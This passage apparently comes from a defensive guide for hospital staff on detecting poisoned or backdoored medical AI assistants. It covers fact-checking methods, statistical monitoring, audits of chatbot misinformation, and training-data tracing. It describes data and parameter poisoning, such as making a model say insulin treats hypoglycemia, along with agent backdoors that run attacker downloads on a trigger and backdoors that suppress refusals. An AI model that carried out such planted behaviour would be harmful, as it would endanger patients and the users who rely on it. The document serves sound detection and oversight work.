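|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | Medical licensing exams |
| PubMedQA | 500 | Research questions with abstracts |
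| MedMCQA | 4,183 | Indian medical entrance exams |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 272 | Clinical facts |
| MMLU professional medicine | 265 | Professional-level medicine |

Models tend to favour answers in certain positions, so the researchers presented the choices in every possible order and averaged the probabilities.

Altogether, the 6,493 medical questions showed no sign of the attack. One likely reason is that an attack on a few concepts affects only the questions about them. Another is that a model taking an exam chooses between given options, while the reviewers judged what it wrote freely. The models' small size may also have contributed. A model with 1.3 billion parameters probably does little better than guessing on a licensing exam, so its score can't fall much.

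Model size cannot be the whole explanation, though. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a far more capable model, also scored similarly on medical tests whether it was fine-tuned on poisoned or clean data. A good exam result is therefore weak evidence that a medical model is free of poisoning.

### Three repairs that did not clearly work

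Alber and colleagues tried three common ways of making a poisoned model safer:

- They added a sentence before each prompt asking the model to follow the best medical evidence and avoid harmful responses.
- They searched 23.5 million abstracts of medical papers for the one most similar to each prompt and placed it before the prompt. The search returned only nine different abstracts in total.
- They fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions with answers, going through the whole set ten times.

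None of these significantly reduced harmful content. But unlike commercial chatbots, the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a request to avoid harm was just more text for them to continue. Alber and colleagues say that results may differ for models with this training.

The test was also not very sensitive. The researchers tried the first two repairs on the 4-billion-parameter model with a poison rate of 0.001%, whose extra harm was barely statistically significant. With samples of similar size, even a repair that removed all the extra harm would have been about as hard to detect as the harm itself. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that these methods work, but it does not prove that they fail.

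### Looking up claims in a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues built a checker that screens a poisoned model's output without changing the model. It checks the output against BIOS, a medical knowledge graph that software compiled from published papers and abstracts. BIOS contains millions of concepts, but the researchers removed synonyms and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

The checker works as follows:

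1. GPT-4 reads the passage and extracts its medical claims as triplets. Its instructions tell it to leave out vague claims, such as one about "a medication".
2. MedCPT, an embedding model trained on searches of the PubMed database and the articles that users clicked, converts the parts of each triplet to embeddings of 768 numbers.
3. Software finds the closest concepts and relations in BIOS. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". If BIOS contains an exact match, the software discards the approximate ones.
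4. The software checks whether the resulting triplet is in BIOS. If it is, the claim passes. If not, the software flags it as possible misinformation.
5. If the original claim contained a negation, the software reverses the verdict.

The last step is necessary because embeddings often fail to distinguish a statement from its negation. An example in the supplement is "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". The statement is true because such a stroke is bleeding in the brain, and aspirin makes bleeding more likely. GPT-4 extracts "aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke". The closest match in the graph's vocabulary is "aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke", and BIOS has no such triplet. The software would normally flag the claim, but a separate language tool, spaCy, detects "does not", so the software reverses the verdict and correctly passes the claim.

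| Claim | Triplet in BIOS | Triplet not in BIOS |
|---|---|---|
| "Drug A treats condition B" | Passes | Flagged |
| "Drug A does not treat condition B" | Flagged | Passes |

The right-hand column relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from the reference as false, so it works only if BIOS is complete. Every gap makes the checker flag a true statement and pass a false denial. For example, if BIOS had no triplet for the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin, the checker would flag a correct warning about the combination but pass "ibuprofen does not interact with warfarin", which an attacker might want patients to believe. The hospital's rules allow the assumption only where an expert has marked the reference as complete.

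Alber and colleagues measured how much each part of the checker improved its F1 score on single triplets. A basic version scored 77.1%. Handling negation raised this to 77.9%, and preferring exact matches raised it to 80.4%. Further handwritten rules, such as that a drug cannot both treat a condition and be contraindicated in it, added only 0.1 points. They left these out of the main experiment because the rules would be impractical for a graph with many kinds of relation.

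Extraction by GPT-4 caused only some of the errors. F1 rose from 80.5% to 83.3% with triplets labelled "manual" in the supplement, presumably extracted by people. It reached 99.3% in a simulation with 100,000 triplets, where the true ones came straight from BIOS and the false ones were scrambled versions that BIOS did not contain. The lookup is therefore almost perfect when BIOS contains every true claim in the same wording. Most of the remaining errors on real text probably come from gaps in BIOS or from matching a claim to the wrong entry.

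BIOS has another weakness as a reference. Software built it from medical papers, and Yang and colleagues showed that fabricated papers can corrupt knowledge graphs built this way.

### What the reported accuracy implies

For whole passages, Alber and colleagues report a precision of 80.3%, a recall of 91.9%, an F1 of 85.7% and an accuracy of 78.1%. Some later accounts misstate the precision. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives it as 81.3%, which is the checker's recall on single triplets. With a recall of 91.9%, that precision would give an F1 of 86.3%, not 85.7%.

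The supplement does not state the share of test passages that were harmful or the false positive rate, but both can be calculated from the four correct figures. The derivation below uses the published rates and is not a result that Alber and colleagues report.

Let h be the share of passages that were harmful. The checker caught 0.919h and missed 0.081h. Since 80.3% of its alarms were right, the false alarms came to

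0.919h × (0.197 / 0.803) ≈ 0.225h.

Missed passages and false alarms together make up all the errors, and an accuracy of 78.1% means that errors were 21.9% of the total:

0.081h + 0.225h = 0.219, and so h ≈ 0.715.

About 71% of the test passages were therefore harmful. False alarms made up 0.225 × 0.715, or about 16%, of all passages. Dividing this by the 28.5% of passages that were sound gives a false positive rate of about 56%. Rounding in the published figures could move either result by about one percentage point.

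The supplement doesn't give the passage counts needed to confirm this directly, but its other results allow some checks. Three alternative versions of the checker also imply that between 71% and 72% of the passages were harmful. The same method, applied to single triplets with the UMLS graph, implies that the checker recognised about 10% of the sound triplets, close to the figure of about 11% in the supplement's text. However, the figures for manually extracted triplets are inconsistent with the other results, because they imply that only 50% of passages were harmful and that the false positive rate was 22%. Either that test used different passages or one of its figures is wrong.

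Because so many of the passages are harmful, a checker can get a high F1 without being able to tell harmful passages from harmless ones. A checker that flagged every passage would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 71%, for an F1 of about 83%. Only one of the four versions that used GPT-4 for extraction had a higher F1.

| Version | Recall | False positive rate (derived) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
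| BIOS with MedCPT | 91.9% | 56% | 85.7% |
| BIOS with BioClinicalBERT | 92.8% | 80% | 82.5% |
| BIOS with BERT | 92.8% | 83% | 82.1% |
| UMLS with MedCPT | 94.5% | 92% | 81.8% |
| Flag every passage | 100% | 100% | 83% |

BERT, a general language model from 2018, and BioClinicalBERT, a version trained further on medical text, both produced more false alarms than MedCPT. UMLS did worst because it is mainly a dictionary that links synonyms from more than 200 medical vocabularies, with few other relations. Alber and colleagues found no path in it from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The version with UMLS had the highest recall of the four because it flagged nearly everything.

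In ordinary use, far fewer than 71% of passages would be harmful. The next table applies the same recall and derived false positive rate to 10,000 passages.

| Harmful passages | Harmful passages caught | Sound passages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,150 (71.5%, as in the test) | 6,570 | 1,610 | 80% |
| 700 (7%) | 643 | 5,250 | 11% |
| 100 (1%) | 92 | 5,590 | 1.6% |

The middle row is close to the share of harmful answers that Kowatek gives for the lowest poison rate. At that share, about eight in nine flagged passages would be false alarms, even though the model is known to be poisoned. If 1% of passages were harmful, pharmacists would have to read about 62 flagged passages to find a harmful one. If the false positive rate were actually 22%, as the manual result implies, precision at 1% would still be only about 4%.

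These calculations assume that the checker performs as well on the hospital's text as on the test passages. It might do better on a modern assistant's fluent answers than on the output of small models, which can be hard to turn into triplets. Only a test on the hospital's own answers could show whether it does.

NYU Langone reports that the checker has 91.9% sensitivity (recall) and quotes the lead researcher, Eric Oermann, saying it "could provide robust protection for medical LLMs". Recall alone is not enough to support that claim. As a first filter, the checker could clear about 43% of answers and pass the rest to a more accurate and expensive checker, but it would still miss about 8% of the harmful passages.

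### Handling claims that the graph does not contain

Most of the false alarms probably come from treating a claim as suspect whenever the graph has no matching triplet. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker, FAITH, that handles missing information differently. FAITH first looks up each medical term in UMLS, so that "haemoptysis" and "hemoptysis" (coughing up blood) count as the same thing. If it can't find a term, it labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it out of the score.

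For the remaining claims, FAITH searches the graph for the shortest path between the two terms. The path may run through other concepts, so the graph doesn't have to contain the exact triplet. The score is high when the path is short and its relations resemble the one in the claim, and lower when the path runs through very general concepts. Scores range from −1, for a contradiction, to 1.

Zhou and colleagues had 20 clinicians grade answers to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores correlated at 0.70 with the clinicians' grades, higher than those of the other automatic methods they tried, including FActScore. The clinicians also marked the most inaccurate claim in each flawed answer. FAITH identified these claims with an F1 of only 62%, but in 83.6% of the flawed answers, the marked claim was among the five it scored lowest. A pharmacist could start with those five instead of reading every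 claim.

UMLS worked reasonably well for FAITH, although it had worked badly for Alber and colleagues. The results are compatible because FAITH can follow indirect paths and does not treat an unknown term as an error. Zhou and colleagues also used a 2025 edition with more than 23 million relationships between 3.4 million concepts.

Because FAITH sets aside claims it cannot verify, it will miss some poisoned ones. If an attacker promotes a new supplement under an invented name, UMLS will not contain that name, and FAITH will not score the claims about it. FAITH also averages the scores of all the claims in an answer, so one dangerous claim among ten good ones may have little effect on the answer's score. To check for poisoning, the hospital should use the scores of individual claims and report the unverifiable ones separately.

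A second source can settle some claims that the graph cannot. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) describes a checker that combines evidence of whether retrieved text entails each claim with evidence of whether a graph of drugs and diseases supports it. A true claim about a recent treatment might be missing from the graph but appear in a guideline.

The hospital can also reduce the number of missing entries by drawing its questions from the interaction table, so that the table always covers the main claim in the answer. Alber and colleagues instead let the models write freely and then looked up the claims in the text. The assistant may still add claims that the table does not cover, and the hospital's rules for "not found" results apply to those.

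## Repeating the checks and interpreting an alarm

One round of checks gives the hospital verdicts on the assistant as it was that day. To learn whether the assistant has got worse since, the staff have to repeat the checks, decide how large a difference matters, and find out what caused it.

### When to run the checks

The staff should run the full check after any event that could change the assistant's answers, including the end of training or fine-tuning, an update from the supplier, an edit to the hidden instructions, and a change to the documents the assistant searches. If possible, they should test a new version before patients use it. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that an update should have to pass automated medical tests and a review by a set number of clinicians. It also proposes a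 permanent record of every change to a model, which would help the staff match an alarm to an update.

The hospital also needs checks at fixed intervals, because it may not hear about every change. The study of 189 commercial services described earlier found 37 suspected changes in a little over four months. The interval also affects how long a fault lasts. If monthly checks always catch the fault, it lasts 15 days on average. If each check has a 50% chance of catching it, the average rises to 45 days. A reasonable compromise is to ask the 30 most dangerous questions every day and the rest once a month.

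Each monthly round should include both a fixed set of questions and a new set. With the fixed set, a worse result can't come from harder questions. But that set covers the same facts every time, and a supplier that logs the questions might train on them. The new questions cover other facts, though their difficulty may vary from month to month. If results improve only on the fixed set, the supplier may have trained on it.

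### How many questions a round needs

Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers are normally wrong, and the staff want to detect a rise to 4%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real rise of this size. If each round uses different questions, the number needed per round is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

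where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. Here that gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 questions.

| Rise in error rate | Questions per round |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 |
| 2% to 10% | 130 |

With 300 questions per round, the hospital has only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%. Asking each question five times produces 1,500 answers, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the 1,500 answers contain about as much information as 357 independent ones (1,500 / (1 + 4 × 0.8)).

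The formula also assumes that every verdict is correct. If the checker instead catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the same rise would appear as an increase in flagged answers from 6.5% to 8.0%, and detecting it would take about 4,700 questions per round. Improving the checker may therefore take less work than writing more questions.

### Comparing the same questions twice

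With a fixed set of questions, the staff can use McNemar's test, a paired comparison that counts only the questions whose verdict has changed. If the assistant is the same as before, a changed verdict is equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Suppose the assistant gets 6 of the 300 questions wrong in September and 12 wrong in October. Treating the rounds as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.15, so chance could easily explain the difference. But if the October errors include all six from September, the six changes are all for the worse. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, which is below the 5% level. If the October errors instead fell on 12 different questions, there would be 12 changes for the worse and six for the better, and the p-value would be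 0.24.

Pairing can therefore reduce the number of questions needed if the errors are stable. If 2.5% of questions go from right to wrong and 0.5% go from wrong to right, about 590 questions are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. If errors fall on different questions each time, the number is again about 1,140.

The staff can measure this instability by running the test twice on the same day. In April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put the same prompts about Russian disinformation to four chatbots in several separate sessions (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). The verdict on whether an answer supported the false claim differed between sessions 3% to 4% of the time for three of the chatbots and 17% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the 17% rate, about 51 of the hospital's 300 verdicts would change between runs of an unchanged model. Comparing the number of bad answers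 in five attempts is more reliable than comparing single answers.

### Many topics and slow changes

A poisoned topic is easier to detect when each topic is tested separately, but testing more topics produces more false alarms. With 20 independent topics tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each topic needs a p-value below 0.25% to raise an alarm.

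That standard is hard to meet for small topics. If the 300 questions cover 20 topics equally, each topic has 15. In a paired comparison, ten of the 15 answers would have to change from right to wrong, with none changing the other way, for the result to pass the corrected threshold. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, instead of the chance of having any. Neither method should delay action on a dangerous answer. If the assistant repeatedly recommends ibuprofen with warfarin, a pharmacist needs to see that advice even if no other answer has changed.

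Slow deterioration is a different problem, because each month may look normal. A running-sum alarm, which statisticians call a CUSUM chart, adds up small excesses over time. With 300 fresh questions a month, the staff expect six errors at a 2% error rate and 12 at 4%. They choose a value between these, such as 8, and update the sum each month:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + errors this month − 8).

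The alarm goes off when the sum reaches 10.

| Month | Errors | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 7 | 11 | 11 |

A separate alarm for any month with 12 or more errors would never have gone off. If the error rate stays at 2%, the running sum causes less than one false alarm in 20 years on average. However, it responds slowly to a sudden change. If the rate jumps to 4%, the sum grows by about four a month and takes about three months to reach 10, so the staff also need the monthly comparison.

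### Why broad scores miss narrow changes

Han and colleagues showed that a harmful change can be narrow. They altered a model's parameters directly, which is model poisoning rather than data poisoning. A language model stores many associations between facts in particular layers. They could edit one layer, about 1.1% of the parameters, to make a model complete "Insulin is a common medication that treats" with "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar) instead of "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar). Insulin lowers blood sugar, so acting on the false statement could kill a patient.

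Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false biomedical facts on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Their attack, which edited the models directly, made the false completions much more probable, even when they reworded the prompt. It did not change the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict ordinary text. Perplexity is a poor measure of medical accuracy, but the researchers also tried prompts unrelated to the planted facts. Direct editing changed the answers to these less than fine-tuning on the false statements did.

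Poisoned fine-tuning data can have a similarly uneven effect. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patient notes after fine-tuning on clean data and for 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned data. Its exam scores were similar overall, but its MedMCQA score was 73.6% with clean data and 69.9% with poisoned data. Each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the 3.7-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Very heavy poisoning can thus measurably lower scores on a broad exam, but ordinary fine-tuning could also cause a drop of that size, and the drop doesn't indicate that the problem concerns vaccines.

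Lighter poisoning may cause no visible drop in the score. Suppose an assistant normally gets 90% of a 1,000-question exam right, including all five questions about warfarin. If poisoning makes it fail those five, its score falls by half a percentage point. Detecting that drop would take about 58,000 questions per round if each round used different questions, but anyone who read the five warfarin answers would notice the failures immediately.

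### NewsGuard's recurring audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has run repeated checks of this kind on public chatbots since 2024. Its trusted reference is its own catalogue of false claims, each with an explanation of why the claim is false. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes the method:

1. Analysts choose ten false claims that are spreading online.
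2. They write three prompts for each claim. One asks about it neutrally, one assumes that it is true, and one tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation.
3. They give all 30 prompts to each chatbot.
4. They rate each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a caveat counts as misinformation.

According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. But the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%, because non-responses fell from 31% to zero as the chatbots adopted web search. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in a press release that if non-responses count as failures, the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%.

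The audits became quarterly, and in January 2026 NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28%. The May 2026 round, published on 8 June, tested 11 chatbots on ten claims, but its public summary gives no overall rate.

Comparisons between rounds are uncertain because NewsGuard uses new claims each time. If the share of chatbots that repeat a claim varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over ten claims has a standard error of 6.3 points, and the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 8.9 points. Chance could then easily explain the fall from 35% to about 28%, and the earlier rise from 18% to 35% would be of borderline statistical significance. Reusing old claims would create a different problem, because they become easier for chatbots to reject as journalists debunk them.

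Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder reports August 2025 rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini, which correspond to three and five answers out of 30. The 95% confidence intervals are 2% to 27% for Claude and 6% to 35% for Gemini, too wide to tell which chatbot did better.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a more recent test with gentler questions. In July 2026, journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions, one neutral and one leading for each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it started correctly, analysed the premise or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed"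 answers gave useful context. The test cannot measure how often ordinary users meet these falsehoods, because all its questions were about false stories.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

NewsGuard also used its method to investigate a suspected case of deliberate poisoning. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them (one English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month), which suggests that the network was writing for search engines and web crawlers. The report quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide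 AI".

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, with three prompts for each claim. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% were non-responses. Fifty-six answers linked directly to Pravda stories that contained false claims. Ukraine's president had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. But when asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact.

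Alyukov and colleagues tested the same idea six weeks later and reached a different conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They used 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard, and collected 416 answers from four chatbots. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts or to prompts about other obscure Pravda stories. The three prompts about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked produced no Pravda citations.

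Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only Pravda. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, relying on obscure ones, and not separating the claims that chatbots repeated from those that chatbots flagged as disinformation.

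NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* responds to criticisms of this kind by arguing that real users do ask leading questions and that propagandists do try to misuse chatbots. NewsGuard also expects later tests to give different results, because chatbots change and new debunks appear. An informal test in November 2025 by UTS (2025), an Australian university, is consistent with that explanation. ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of NewsGuard's Pravda claims as false and linked to fact-checkers.

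The gap between 34% and 5% is weak evidence that either study is wrong, because the studies used different prompts, chatbots, dates and definitions of failure. The Harvard study's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, so we can learn little from them about other Pravda claims. NewsGuard tested more claims, but it has a commercial interest in the problem because it supplies data for AI safeguards.

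The two explanations can both be true, because a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare describes false stories that spread through fringe sites until AI systems pick them up, and argues that some of these campaigns are deliberate. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda targets data voids, since it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, but they accept that they cannot rule it out.

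Other evidence also suggests that the supply of reliable sources matters. NPR cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools were more often inaccurate when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. But publishing a correction does not always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several chatbots both before and after publishing its own checks.

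Neither Pravda study could show whether the false claims had entered the models' training data, because the answers may have come from web search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The archive contained 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. This does not prove that any model learned from the pages, because developers filter the data first. DFRLab also found nearly 10,000 archived pages from another Russian operation but could not get Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to reproduce any of that operation's articles. DFRLab could not properly test the model for Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after its training data ended in December 2023.

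### Finding the cause of an alarm

The Pravda dispute shows why the staff should test possible causes separately. Suppose the October round flags the assistant for recommending ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin. The staff can work through six steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

1. They repeat the question 20 times in fresh conversations with the same settings. If the bad answer keeps returning, they can rule out chance. If it never returns, it was probably a rare random error, although the zero-failures bound allows a true rate of up to 14%.

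2. They check the date of the reference entry and compare it with the current drug label and guideline. If these still advise against the combination, an outdated reference is not the cause. If the advice has changed, the assistant may be right, and the staff correct the table.

3. They reword the question and put it in different patient cases. If the error appears with every wording, they can rule out a simple misreading of the original question. The planted facts in Han and colleagues' experiment also survived rewording, but so can an ordinary mistake that the model learned from bad web pages. An error that depends on one word or phrase needs further testing, because that phrase could be a trigger.

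4. They switch off retrieval, so that the model answers without searching for documents. If the error remains, poisoned retrieval is not its only cause. If the error disappears, the staff restore the documents one at a time to find which of them changes the answer.

5. They ask the previous version of the model, and the version from before any fine-tuning. If only the new version makes the error, they look for its cause among the changes between the two. If every version makes it, they can rule out the latest update. They also ask models from other developers, since an error that all of them share probably comes from widely available text.

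6. They search the training data, if the developer has published it, for documents that make the false claim. Without such documents, they have little basis for distinguishing poisoned training from ordinary error.

The fourth step works best if the hospital controls the document store. With a public chatbot, the staff may see only the links in its answer. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. Switching off search is also less informative for recent events, because the model may never have learned about them.

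If retrieval is the cause, the hospital can block the offending site. NewsGuard warns that this gives limited protection against Pravda, which keeps adding new domains and copies stories that remain available elsewhere. For a model that the hospital downloaded, the fifth step should include comparing its checksum with the official file's, which Han and colleagues recommend for detecting altered parameters. A match rules out tampering after release but not poisoning during training.

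### Searching the training data

OLMoTrace is a tool for the last step. It searches the complete training data of the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published. For one 32-billion-parameter model, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

1. In advance, software builds an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This makes it possible to look up a phrase much as one looks up a word in a dictionary.
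2. For each position in the model's answer, the software finds the longest run of words that also appears verbatim in the training data. It discards runs that continue past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match.
3. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 of them for an answer of typical length.
4. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many relevant words they share with the question and answer.

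The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. The staff could open the matching documents, see where they came from, and check whether they recommend ibuprofen with warfarin or only contain the same phrase in another context.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of harmless pages, and the model may have learned the false claim from a page that words it differently, which the search can miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that after the variables in a copied passage of code were renamed, OLMoTrace found only short fragments that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first. An attacker who uses a language model to write 2,000 differently worded articles would create a similar problem, so the staff also need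 to search for the drug names and for paraphrases of the claim.

Influence functions come closer to measuring each document's contribution, but Liu and colleagues consider them to require too much computation for trillions of tokens. They are practical in narrower studies. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes one that traced how a model learned to reason about people's beliefs and intentions. The staff could ask specialists to apply the method to a short list of suspicious documents.

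If the training data are secret but the parameters are public, the staff can test whether the model has memorised a suspicious document. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of a 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023, which probably made it easier to memorise. A failure to reproduce an article is weaker evidence that the model did not learn from it, since a model can learn a claim without memorising the text.

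Even a document that the model has memorised may contain an honest mistake. Evidence of poisoning would be stronger if the staff found hundreds of pages that made the same false claim, had the same owner and were published shortly before the developer collected the data. The best test would be to train a copy of the model without those pages and ask it about ibuprofen and warfarin. Few hospitals could afford to do that for a large model, but a developer could try it with a smaller one.

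## Hidden triggers that ordinary test questions do not set off

A backdoored model answers normally when its trigger is absent. If none of the hospital's 300 questions names the clinic that triggers the bad advice about ibuprofen, the assistant can pass the test every month, even if the reference is perfect.

### The chance of meeting a trigger by accident

Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, and the staff test the assistant with 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

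1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 10,000 prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the trigger appears in ordinary use. An invented string of symbols might never appear until the attacker sends it, and a trigger that depends on a future date can't appear in today's prompts. Questions that staff write are also less varied than real ones, and a trigger may not work every time it appears.

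### A planted command in an agent

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer, so a backdoor can do damage before anyone reads the output. Hu and colleagues trained agents from scratch with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. All later training was clean. It used example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks correctly.

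The poisoned documents linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to slip into something the agent reads. The other was a company's name in a file path, which a user might include in an ordinary request. The researchers wrote about 1,000 new prompts for each trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. The table gives the results for the largest agent after all its training, averaged over three training runs.

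| Trigger | Prompts with the command at least once in 32 answers | Single answers with the command |
|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string of symbols | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean training did not remove the behaviour. For the file-path trigger, the 32-answer figure was 92.0% after training on example conversations, 91.3% after training on paired answers and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was 30.2% after pretraining, before any of these stages, because the model had not yet learned the format of the conversations.

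Ordinary tests revealed almost no sign of the poisoning. On a standard set of 300 command-line requests without a trigger, the poisoned models produced planted commands 0.0% of the time. On the researchers' own tasks without the rare string, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. At that rate, a tester would need about 5,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

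Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the 32-answer figure rose from 13.1% for the smallest agent to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they could not train one to test this.

The planted command never appeared when models were trained on 250 poisoned documents, although that number was enough to make models produce gibberish in the experiment described earlier. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the training text, the rare string produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. A backdoor that makes an agent carry out a specific action thus seems to need more poisoned documents than one that produces nonsense. It is not yet known whether attackers could plant more flexible behaviour, such as commands adapted to each computer.

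### What a single answer can miss

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 answers contains the command is a reasonable way to measure the danger, because an attacker needs only one success. But it overstates how often a checker who asks once would see the command. Even with the file-path trigger in the prompt, a single answer from the largest agent would look normal about half the time. If the trigger occurs in only 1 of 100,000 prompts, a checker who asks 10,000 random prompts once each has about a 5% chance of seeing the command, compared with 9.5% if every triggered answer contained it.

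Repeating the same prompt helps less than one might expect. In the experiment, the command appeared in none of the 32 answers for 7.3% of triggered prompts. If every answer had a 50.9% chance of containing it, this would happen for fewer than one prompt in a billion. The trigger must therefore work often on some prompts and hardly ever on others.

Changing the prompt is more effective than repeating it. At the average rate, one answer to each of five different triggered prompts would reveal the command about 97% of the time (1 − 0.491⁵), compared with 92.7% for 32 answers to a single prompt. For the rare string, one answer to each of 32 different prompts would reveal the command about 44% of the time, compared with 10.5% for 32 answers to one prompt. The hospital still needs to repeat its questions to allow for randomness, but staff testing a suspected trigger should first put it in many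 different questions.

### ToxScreen: trying one token after another

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can search for it. Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, to measure how well such searches work. They fine-tuned six models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on data in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the examples were poisoned. The triggers included a single word, a phrase, a group of related names and a style of writing. For each configuration, they trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

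The attacks had four objectives. The table shows the success rate of the strongest backdoor for each. These rates varied widely between the six models.

| Objective | Planted behaviour | Success rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | Complies with harmful requests | 22% to 82% |
| Misclassification | Labels harmful messages as safe | 15% to 100% |
| Sentiment steering | Answers in a strongly negative tone | 5% to 85% |
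| Entity steering | Speaks badly of one named person | 55% to 100% |

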